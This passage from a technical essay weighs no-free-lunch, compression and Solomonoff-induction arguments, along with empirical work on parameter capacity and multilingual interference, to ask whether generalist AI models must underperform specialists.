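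LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized". The arithmetic is correct, but the same conclusion holds for every finite device. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could compute at most 2^(10^80) functions, which is still a vanishingly small share of the total.

The count also doesn't depend on whether a network is a specialist or a generalist. Two neural networks could have the same design and the same number of parameters, with one trained only on chess and the other on text about every subject. The count is identical for both because it covers all the functions that a network could compute under any setting of its parameters. A bigger network has a higher limit, whatever its training, so the count is at most an argument for bigger networks.

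Another problem is that the count gives every function equal weight, as the no-free-lunch average does. Almost all of these functions are patternless lists of answers. Under such a function, switching a single fiber on or off while someone looks at a cat could change the answer from yes to no for no reason. Nobody would want a system to compute such a function, and nobody could specify one, because that would take about 2^1,000,000 bits.

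A more useful comparison is with the number of tasks that someone could describe. If descriptions can be up to a billion characters long, about the length of a thousand long books, and each character takes eight bits, there are fewer than 2^(8 × 10^9 + 1) of them. That is far below the limit of 2^(3.2 × 10^15) for brains. This doesn't prove that a brain could learn every task described, since the limit is only an upper bound and some of the tasks may be impossible. But it means that a system could miss almost every possible function and still do everything that anyone would ever ask of it.

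### A definition that leaves out useless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) as a goal in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They measure SAI by how fast it learns. Their definition is closest to the one Chollet proposed in 2019, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they reject human performance as the benchmark.

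They require utility to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. They don't define it, though they mention economic value and societal agreement as possibilities, and they consider the choice of definition largely irrelevant to their argument. But the exclusion protects SAI from the no-free-lunch theorem. Without the useless tasks, nothing in the theorem prevents a single learning method from being the best on all the remaining tasks. A defender of AGI can make the same exclusion, so the theorem is no more of an obstacle to AGI, defined this way, than to SAI.

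The proposed measure also needs a task distribution. Suppose one system learns a new board game in a day and a new trade in a month, while another takes a month for the game and a day for the trade. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how many games and trades they have to learn.

An SAI could also be a generalist that learns each new skill and keeps all the old ones, or a common learning method that produces a separate specialist for each task. Goldfeder and colleagues lean toward the second, since they favor a diversity of models and doubt that any single system could adapt as people do. But their definition allows both, so building an SAI wouldn't by itself confirm the forecast that specialists will prevail.

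### Narrow among functions, broad among jobs

In the forecast, "specialized" has to mean narrow among the tasks people want done, but the theorem and the counting argument show only that every system is narrow among all possible functions. Suppose human work consists of a million distinct tasks, and one system can do all of them while a chess program can do only one. Both systems can compute practically none of the 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions, yet the first could replace every worker.

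Both sides of the 2025 exchange agree that a finite system must fit some target distribution, but this doesn't limit how wide the distribution can be. It could cover all human work. A system that fit that distribution would be specialized in the sense that Hassabis concedes, but it would still count as a generalist for the forecast.

Wolpert's formula does support a weaker claim. If developers choose from the same methods with the same resources, the best method for radiology alone will be at least as good at radiology as the best method for a mix of radiology and law. This is because developers who care only about radiology could also choose the method that is best for the mix. The two methods may be equally good at radiology, though, and the formula doesn't give the size of any difference.

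The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with specialists having a large lead in their own fields, a small lead, or none. Suppose one method scores 100 on radiology and 20 on law, a second scores 20 and 100, and a third scores 98 on both. If the two fields matter equally, the third method is best overall, averaging 98 against 60 for each of the others, and each specialist leads by only two points in its own field. If the third method scored 70 on both, it would still be best overall, but the specialists would lead by 30 points in their own fields. If it scored 100 on both, they would have no lead.

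## Why a structured world leaves room for generalists

The main reply to the no-free-lunch argument is that real tasks have much in common, because the world is full of patterns. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, points out that a general AI "is only required to perform well in one universe". This reply is plausible, but it doesn't show how much performance a generalist loses compared with a specialist. To work that out, we need ways to measure both patterns and losses.

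### Measuring patterns by the length of a program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of a million ones with the results of a million coin tosses. The words "one million ones" describe the first string completely. The second would probably take about a million bits to describe, because it has no pattern to exploit.

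Almost all possible strings, like the coin tosses, cannot be shortened much. A program is itself a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs with n−k bits or fewer. Each program produces only one string, but there are 2^n strings of n bits. So the share of these strings that a program at least k bits shorter can produce is less than 2^(1−k). For example, fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by 21 bits, which is less than three bytes.

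Real data compress much better than data drawn uniformly at random. No general method can find the exact Kolmogorov complexity of a file, but the size of the compressed file plus the decompression program gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. If all text collections of the original size were equally likely, the chance of drawing one that compresses this well would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. When they shuffled the data before compressing them, the text took 836.7 megabytes and the speech 9.69 gigabytes, so part of the saving came from the order of the data and not just from wasteful storage.

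### Whether one kind of network fits unrelated data

A learner also needs a pattern that connects inputs to answers. Goldblum and colleagues tested for such patterns by using trained networks to compress the answers in a dataset. If a network gives the correct answer a high probability, that answer takes only a fraction of a bit to record. The total size also includes the compressed network and about 2.5 kilobytes of code. This total was well below the space needed to list the answers directly for most of the data tables they tried and for two collections of small photographs.

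Goldblum and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no network of limited size can do noticeably better than chance on a large enough set of questions with random answers. A network that did could be used to compress those answers, which is impossible because they are already incompressible.

The researchers also tested networks on data they weren't designed for. A *convolutional* network is designed for images, on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers turned each row of tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into a small image, with the columns as pixels. Neighboring pixels in these images had no special connection, but the networks still predicted well.

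Simplicity explains most of this success. Suppose a trained network can be compressed to K bits and has learned from n examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on the training data by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For example, if K is 1,000, n is 50,000 and δ is 1%, the difference is at most about 8 percentage points. The formula is the same for images and tables, and it guarantees good results whenever a network with a short description fits enough data.

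The experiment shows that assumptions meant for photographs don't prevent a network from learning about airline delays, though the network might not match a method designed for tables. The researchers trained a separate network on each table, so the result is evidence for a general learning method, not for a single model with every skill.

### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

Language models also favor simple data. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of numbers from short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, starting from i = 0. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates it. The effect was strongest in the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

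GPT-3 might have acquired this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. These models generated binary sequences of 100 symbols, and the researchers measured the length of the shortest block that would produce each sequence by repetition. The average was 98.36 for random sequences and about 98.00 for the untrained models, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Trained versions averaged between 46 and 61, so in this test nearly all of the preference came from training.

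Other networks are much more strongly biased toward simple functions before any training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that answer yes or no for each of 128 inputs. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions of this kind. They set the parameters at random many times and recorded which function the network computed. A function with complexity K, estimated with a compression measure, appeared with probability roughly 2^(−K).

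This rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so simple functions as a group are about as likely as complex ones. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions with complexity 100 would together be 2^16 (about 65,000) times as likely as those with complexity 20. A network would then have far too many complicated ways to fit its training data.

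Earlier studies couldn't change the strength of the networks' preference for simple functions, so some other property might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the true function was simple, while all the networks did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

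Tests on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern, though those systems were too big for the full calculation. The authors say their account explains why large networks can generalize at all, but not why some generalize better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in foundation models comes from other biases, which arise during training.

A preference for simplicity can also mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is likely to be a shortcut, which works on the training data and similar test data but fails elsewhere. For example, an image classifier might identify a water bird by the water behind it. The paper recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. A generalist therefore can't favor simplicity equally on every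 task.

### What a general rule loses on a coin

Yudkowsky's example in MIRI's reply to Chollet allows an exact comparison between a specialist and a more general learner. Each has to predict the flips of a coin that comes up heads 73% of the time. The specialist was built for this coin and always gives heads a probability of 73%. The general learner knows nothing about the coin and uses *Laplace's rule of succession*. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

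(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

It therefore starts at 50%. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3.

A common way to score such predictions is the *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits. Someone who always says 50% loses one bit per flip. A confident prediction loses few bits if it is right and many if it is wrong. A predictor's *regret* is how much more it loses than another chosen predictor on the same data.

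The table gives the total loss over 1,000 flips, rounded to whole bits, for three coins. It includes another predictor that Yudkowsky suggests, which uses Laplace's rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails.

| Predictor | 730 heads | 500 heads | 70 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads 73% | 841 | 1,172 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 1,005 | 372 |
| Laplace's rule with a head start | 843 | 1,016 | 530 |
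| Always gives heads 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The specialist beats Laplace's rule by only about 5 bits out of 841 on the coin it was built for. Nearly all of that gap comes from early flips, before the general rule has enough data to estimate the coin's bias well. On the coin with 70 heads, the specialist loses almost five times as much as the general rule.

The predictor with a head start does only about 2 bits worse than the specialist on the specialist's own coin, but can still learn about other coins. A system can therefore begin with specialized knowledge without being limited to it. Yudkowsky uses this distinction to question Chollet's claim that a human brain would be helpless in an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed 73% rule or like the predictor with a head start.

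If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads and loses about 0.92 bits per flip forever. A person would soon see the pattern and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky ranks the fixed rule, Laplace's rule and a human in increasing order of generality, because each does well in a wider range of the environments our world tends to produce.

### From one coin to a million specialists

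The same reasoning applies to any list of specialists, including ones that look for patterns. Suppose a generalist starts by averaging the predictions of K specialists with equal weights. After each observation, it multiplies each specialist's weight by the probability that specialist gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Specialists that predict badly soon have almost no influence.

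Let P₁, P₂, …, P_K be the probabilities that the specialists gave to the whole sequence of observations. The generalist's probability for the sequence is their average:

(P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) / K ≥ P_best / K.

None of these probabilities is negative, so the average can't be less than the best one divided by K. Converting both sides to log loss gives

generalist's loss ≤ best specialist's loss + log₂ K.

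For a million specialists, log₂ K is about 20 bits, which is the most the generalist can lose in total to the best specialist, however many predictions it makes. Doubling the number of specialists raises this limit by only one bit. Laplace's rule is a mixture of this kind, because it gives the same predictions as an equal average over every possible bias of the coin.

The bound holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the bound only compares the generalist with the specialists on its list. No method has an expected loss below one bit per toss on fair coin tosses, and the generalist will miss the repeating pattern of heads and tails if its list contains only coin specialists.

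*Solomonoff induction*, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, extends the list to every possible program. The weights can't all be equal because the list is infinite, so each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. The mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a predictor with starting weight w. Solomonoff induction therefore trails any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program in bits, plus a fixed constant. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will produce more output.

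Lattimore and Hutter used this preference for short programs to answer the no-free-lunch theorems. They first proved that some algorithm does better than chance if problems occur with the probabilities Solomonoff's method assigns, a result they call "extremely weak". They then studied a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits its training data. If the inputs are simple and the training examples are a small share of a large set, its error rate is at most roughly twice the complexity of the true function, in bits, divided by the number of examples. For a function with a complexity of 500 bits, the error rate after 100,000 examples would be at most about 1%.

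The training examples also have to be well spread across the possible inputs. In one of their cases there are 16 inputs, each with four bits, and the answer is the first bit. A preference for simple rules doesn't help a learner that sees only the eight inputs starting with 0. It will probably conclude that the answer is always 0, and get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which inputs it sees, it will very likely find the right rule.

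### Why patterned data are not enough

All of this is open to Wolpert's objection that knowing the world isn't uniform doesn't tell us which algorithm suits it. If every coin came up heads a thousand times and then tails forever, a very short program could describe the flips, but Laplace's rule would predict heads with near certainty just as the tails began. So evidence that data compress well doesn't by itself show that a given learner will find the right pattern.

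Goldblum and colleagues can partly answer this. Besides running a general compression program, they used trained networks to compress the answers, which shows that the assumptions built into the networks fit those datasets. But they acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that the same will hold for all real datasets. Wolpert has a similar reply to Lattimore and Hutter. He says that they assume a distribution over problems that favors short programs and then show that some algorithms are better under it, which the no-free-lunch theorems never ruled out.

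Another difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language in which the programs are written. A strange cubic formula is simple in a language that has a single symbol for it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any distribution can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the most probable things.

The usual reply is that one language can imitate another using an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Changing the language therefore changes every complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in their own result to be around 100 to 500 bits. Constants that size hardly matter for a dataset of a billion bits, but they could completely change the answer for a dataset of 16 bits.

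The past success of the preference for simplicity can't justify relying on it now without assuming that the future resembles the past. Wolpert illustrates this with two imaginary professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Jones's so far, but there are as many possible worlds in which Jones's do better from now on as there are worlds in which Smith's stay ahead.

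Ebtekar and colleagues prove this for systems that learn how to learn. The proof treats each complete problem as a single question whose answer is a whole function. In the earlier case with three bits, there are 256 possible functions. If every sequence of functions is equally likely, then even after a system has fully solved ten such problems, each of the 256 is still equally likely to be the eleventh. More experience can't help by itself, because the system needs some assumption to carry that experience over to new problems.

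Evolution doesn't avoid this either. The same researchers imagine creatures that each compute one fixed function and die when it gives a wrong answer. If the first population contains every function equally often, the survivors of three days of testing do no better than chance on the fourth. For selection to produce creatures that generalize, the first population must already favor some functions. In nature it might well have done so, since simple arrangements of molecules form more often than complicated ones. That would explain where our assumptions came from, but it wouldn't prove that they will keep working.

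This objection also applies to the language models. The trained GPT-2 models favored repetitive sequences far more than the untrained ones did, so most of this bias came from past data. Relying on it for new data assumes that the new data will resemble the past data, which the past data can't establish.

### A guarantee that does not assume a simple world

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by changing what a learner has to achieve. They show that no method we could actually obtain would do much better than a certain general one, and they don't try to show that the world is simple.

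The researchers call everything a learner can look up its *information vantage point*. For an AI with an internet connection, this includes its own stored files and whatever it can download. Information is more accessible if a shorter instruction can retrieve it. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short download command can fetch it. They then apply Solomonoff induction to programs that can use all of this information, so a huge program has a large weight if a short command can retrieve it.

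This greatly reduces a specialist's possible lead. If a specialist's shortest program is one megabyte long, ordinary Solomonoff induction could lose up to 8 million bits to it. If anyone can download the specialist with a 500-bit command, the new version loses at most about 500 bits plus a fixed constant.

The theorem covers rivals that can't be downloaded as well. Write q for the available information, p for the rival's program and x for the data that both have to predict. Then, up to a constant that doesn't depend on any of them,

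regret ≤ (complexity of x given q) − (complexity of x given both q and p).

The right-hand side is the number of bits that the rival's program would save someone who already had q and wanted to describe the data. The general method can therefore lose badly only to a rival that contains extra information about the data. For example, a program with next year's sports results written into it would easily win a forecasting contest, but nobody can write that program today except by luck. Another theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to create much of this extra information, even if it uses random numbers.

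This answers the objection about languages fairly well. If people have several programming languages, the available information can include interpreters for all of them, and choosing one takes only a short instruction. The constant still depends somewhat on an underlying computer, but the researchers argue that it can be made small.

The theorem can answer the circularity objection without implying that tomorrow will resemble today. If the world stopped following any pattern, the general method would fail, but so would every rival that people could build. In that sense, the method is the best available choice, though it isn't guaranteed to predict well. A theorem doesn't seem able to offer more without an assumption about the world, but this is enough to compare generalists with specialists.

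The method the theorem describes can't be computed, however, and any computable predictor may do arbitrarily worse than some rival. The rival can run the same program and confidently predict the opposite, on data chosen to make the rival right. Ebtekar and colleagues also leave the trade-off between computing time and data to other work.

The theorem also applies only to log loss, under which a learner can hedge by giving probabilities. If the learner must instead guess zero or one, an adversary can choose a sequence on which every guess is wrong. One of two strategies, always guessing zero or always guessing one, would be right at least half the time on that sequence, so the regret can be very large even though both strategies are trivially simple. The researchers suspect that a weaker bound holds for other scoring rules, but they haven't proved one.

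The theorem also does not show that real AI systems resemble the ideal method, though there is some encouraging evidence. Researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction, and transformers that write out their reasoning can carry out a wider range of computations than those that answer at once. But Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether networks favor short programs in general, or how ordinary training affects this.

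### How much breadth costs in data

A generalist that can draw on a list of specialists needs roughly as much extra data as it takes to identify which one to use. With a million equally plausible specialists, this adds at most 20 bits to its total prediction loss, the same as the loss from guessing 20 fair coin tosses. If the task changes and the generalist starts afresh, it may incur that loss again. A thousand separate tasks could add up to 20,000 bits in total, which would matter if each task had only a few observations. But users often say what they want, and a request to translate a letter into Portuguese identifies the task before the first prediction.

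A system also loses little when it has to choose a learning method by its accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. By their formula, there is a 99% probability that the winner's true error rate is at most about 2.4 percentage points above its test result (they give the looser figure of 3.4), so luck probably explains little of its score, even with so many candidates. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

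They also combined image classifiers. GoogLeNet, a small network, scored 75.2% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and 69.8% on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Swin-B, a bigger network, scored 64.2% on CIFAR-100 and 83.6% on ImageNet. A weighted combination that favored the small network unless the data supported the big one scored 75.4% and 83.2%, about as well as the better network on each. With a different large network, though, the combination scored 3.2 points below GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100.

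A specialist can still have a large and lasting advantage if it contains information that the generalist can't get. For example, a hospital's private scans might make its diagnostic system better than any public one, which is consistent with the regret theorem. But the advantage would come from the scans, and a generalist with access to them could learn from them too.

So premise 1, that no method is best on all problems, gives little reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists by much on the tasks people care about. Where good specialists exist and a generalist can consult them, it usually needs only slightly more data than they do. But it could need far more compute. If it had to run a million specialists side by side to find the right one, it would need about a million times as much compute as a single specialist.

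## Finite parameters: when skills compete for room in one model

The specialists that a generalist consults all take up memory. If one neural network contains them all, they must fit within a fixed number of parameters and, according to premise 2, compete for room. How much this matters depends on how many parameters the network has and how many of them different skills can share.

### How much a parameter can hold

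Part of a model's capacity goes to knowledge and part to skill. Nobody has a unit for skill, but researchers can measure knowledge in bits if they invent the facts themselves. For example, if they pick a date at random from 1,024 possible dates, it takes 10 bits to record, and a model can't infer it from other facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each had a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. These facts come to about 47.6 bits per person. They wrote the facts up as short English biographies and trained language models with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these. They used the probabilities that each model gave to the correct names and facts to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

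When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The depth and width of the network made little difference. With only 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Training used 16-bit numbers. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits afterwards barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

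In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of *tokens*, the words and word fragments language models read, instead of biographies. A random string has no pattern, so a model can only memorize it. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorized small collections completely. On larger collections, the amount they memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

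Other tests give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method with random labels and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for a small set of extra parameters attached to an existing model, and treats this as a lower bound. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeats the biography test with as few as three possible values per parameter, and finds that the measured capacity of some models collapsed during training. Most of these results lie between 1 and 4 bits per parameter.

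### What a trillion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is enough for 42 billion of the invented biographies, not counting the names, or about five times the number of people alive. The total would be 125 gigabytes at 1 bit per parameter and 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia has 4.5 billion words and that all English textbooks, excluding overlaps, would add less than 16 billion. They believe that together these contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters could hold over 140 times as much.

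This refers to the facts in the text, not its exact wording. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would have only about a quarter of a bit per token, while recording a choice between two equally likely words takes a whole bit. The model would therefore have to keep mainly what recurs in the training text.

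Limited capacity can be an advantage. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until they ran out of capacity. With still more text, they memorized less of it and got better at predicting new passages. One theory is that a model with no room to store examples separately has to rely on what they have in common.

The trillion-parameter figures extrapolate 2,000-fold from the largest models in the biography tests, but there is some evidence from models with over a trillion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 openly available models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions that ranged from easy to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in parameters added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the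 field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. It may have run out of room, or its training text may have mentioned those people too rarely.

Li also found no significant change over time in how many facts a model of a given size knows. But for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, Li accepts an estimate that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Limited capacity is therefore a more lasting problem for rare facts than for skills, though rare facts are also what a system with web access can most easily look up.

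### How one task can harm or help another

Goldfeder and colleagues give two causes of negative transfer, a shortage of capacity and conflicting gradients. They take both from a 2017 survey, written when networks were far smaller.

A *gradient* lists how fast the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. Training moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on one task alone brings the error on that task to zero, at w = 1 for A and w = −1 for B. If both tasks count equally, the two gradients cancel at w = 0, so training stops there with an error of 1 on each task.

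A second parameter would solve the problem, because each task could have its own. The conflict in this example is therefore due to a lack of room. But in a real network, training may fail to separate two tasks even when there is enough room.

Tasks in a large network usually interact through its *features*, the internal signals that its later layers use. For example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. A network can handle both meanings by first detecting the language, but this takes extra units. If no units are free, training may produce a compromise that is worse for both languages. But a feature that detects plurals is useful in both, so German examples can improve the network's English. This is *positive transfer*, where training on one task improves performance on another.

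The amount of data also matters. Suppose two tasks each require estimating one number, 1.0 for the first and 1.2 for the second, and each task has n noisy examples with variance 1. A specialist averages its own examples and has an expected squared error of 1/n. A model that averages all the examples has twice as much data, but its estimate centers on 1.1, which is off by 0.1 for each task. Its expected squared error on each task is 0.1² + 1/(2n).

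| Examples per task | Error of each specialist | Error of the shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 |

Sharing helps when examples are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful, which is one reason to expect languages with little text to gain more from joint training than English does. A model with room for a second number could start with the shared estimate and separate the tasks as more data came in.

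Something similar happens in language models. When there is little text on a subject, developers have to repeat it during training, and after enough repetitions the model stops learning anything useful from it. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), mixing in plentiful general text let the researchers repeat the scarce text many more times. For one experiment, they predicted that 35 repetitions would be best for a set of Wikipedia text and 17 for a set of scientific papers.

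But other text can also greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk, so that only one training token in eight was useful. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models held only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they held less: models trained without junk had stored 1.3 times as much after only 100. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The models had the same number of parameters with and without the token, so a shortage of parameters did not cause most of the loss.

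### What happens as developers add languages

Multilingual training is the best-studied case, because researchers can add languages in steps and measure the same ability in each. Adding the first few languages often helps, especially for languages with little text, but adding more can make a model of fixed size worse at every language. Researchers call this the *curse of multilinguality*.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a large version of the effect in models that convert informal spellings into standard ones. Performance peaked at two or three languages and was about 40% lower with twelve. Total training data grew with each language, so a shrinking supply of data can't explain the drop. When the researchers capped the total, performance fell by about 52%.

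Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran a much larger study. They trained models 774 times, with sizes from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and some of the mixtures contained as many as 50 languages in equal shares. They measured a version of log loss that allows comparison between languages, and fitted it with this formula:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

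K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the language under test. L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its dataset became. The rest is *reducible loss*, one part of which falls as the model grows and the other as the data grow. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

The exponent 0.11 is positive, so languages compete for capacity. Going from one language to ten at the same model size multiplies the size part of the loss by 10^0.11, or about 1.29. The exponent −0.04 reflects positive transfer, because a model needs slightly less text in each language when it also trains on others. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 32% less text per language. By the same formula, ten times as many languages would need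 about 1.75 times as many parameters.

The researchers also compared models trained on two languages with models trained on one. They scored each pair of languages, with negative scores meaning interference. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, though close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. Scores improved as models grew and got worse as training went on. The decline during training matches the table above, where sharing helps less as the number of examples grows.

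*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found almost no curse of multilinguality in models with 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept the English text at 40 billion tokens and divided another 60 billion among 25 to 400 languages. When each language had its natural share of the text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages had a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, or about 1%.

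This is a mild test because, at their natural shares, the rarest few hundred languages contribute little text and so add little for the model to learn. The researchers attribute the curse to finite capacity combined with noisy data from rare languages, rather than to the number of languages itself. They also tried adding languages in stages. Each addition temporarily made the model worse at the languages it had already learned, but it recovered, and the order did not reduce the final interference.

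In theory, adding languages to a model may take very little extra room. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent text only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The researchers still measured the curse of multilinguality in practice, so ordinary training may not use the available space as well as it could.

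### Whether interference shrinks as models grow

When languages compete for room in one model, making the model larger mostly solves the problem. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) covers models that read text as images. Adding languages to the original four lowered the scores for those four on all five benchmarks, even though the amount of data per language stayed the same. A larger model trained on all the languages beat the smaller four-language and English-only models on every benchmark.

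*English is Not All You Need* (2026) covers later training on particular tasks. Training in extra languages usually helped or made no difference. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, when it called other software. The 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models kept their gains. Gato, the 2022 system that Richards cited as evidence for specialization, had only about 1.2 billion parameters, so its results are a poor guide to today's much larger models.

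However, these results don't show that a large generalist matches a specialist of the same size. The pixel study compared its large multilingual model only with smaller specialists. In the formula from Longpre and colleagues, ten languages multiply the part of the loss that depends on model size by 1.29, whether the model is large or small. That part shrinks toward zero as the model grows, so the specialist's lead shrinks too, but the lead stays the same proportion of the loss that a larger model could still remove.

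### Splitting a model among ten domains

Languages are an easy case because they describe the same world, often with similar grammar. For a harder case, suppose ten domains have nothing in common and a model splits its N parameters evenly among them. Each domain gets N/10 parameters, while a specialist of the same size can use all N for one domain.

When Longpre and colleagues trained models only on English, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as N^(−0.41), where N is the number of parameters. With a tenth of the parameters, that part would be about 2.6 (10^0.41) times as large. DeepMind's earlier Chinchilla study, from 2022, found an exponent of 0.34, which gives a factor of about 2.2. For Longpre and colleagues' other single-language models, exponents ranged from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, which would give factors from 1.8 to 4.4.

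The difference in total loss is proportionally smaller. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the English formula gives a size part of 0.038 for the specialist and 0.099 for the divided model. If both have a trillion tokens for the domain, their total losses are about 0.754 and 0.815, a difference of 8%. At a trillion parameters, far beyond the range of the experiments, the gap in loss would shrink from 0.060 to 0.009.

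A small gap in average loss can still matter. One theory of why loss falls this way is that models learn the most common skills first, so the remaining loss comes from rare ones. A radiologist who wants help with an unusual tumor may need knowledge that the divided model lacks.

Ten times as many parameters would remove the penalty, since there would be N parameters for each domain. Ten separate specialists have the same total, so the larger model can hold what they hold. Finite capacity therefore limits how much fits into a model of a given size, but it doesn't require the skills to be in separate models.

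A model needs fewer parameters when domains share skills. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) assume that all domains share the same basic skills but have separate specialized ones. If the basic skills take up H of a model's capacity N, and K domains are equally demanding, each domain can use H + (N − H)/K of that capacity, because the model stores the basic skills only once. The table applies this formula to ten domains, using the English exponent of 0.41 and assuming that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters.

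| Share of the original capacity used for common basics | Size part of the loss, compared with a specialist of equal size | Parameters needed to match the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 times | 10 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 8.2 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 5.5 times |
| 90% | 1.04 times | 1.9 times |

Dai and Zheng tested their theory on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 kinds of text. The simple version of the theory had an average error of 2.1% when predicting the losses of models left out of the fitting, and a fuller version that accounts for limited data had an error of 1.5%. The best earlier formula had an error of 2.2% but needed 595 adjustable numbers, compared with 51 for the simple version. These results support the idea that skills compete for capacity, though a formula that doesn't include competition predicted the losses nearly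 as well.

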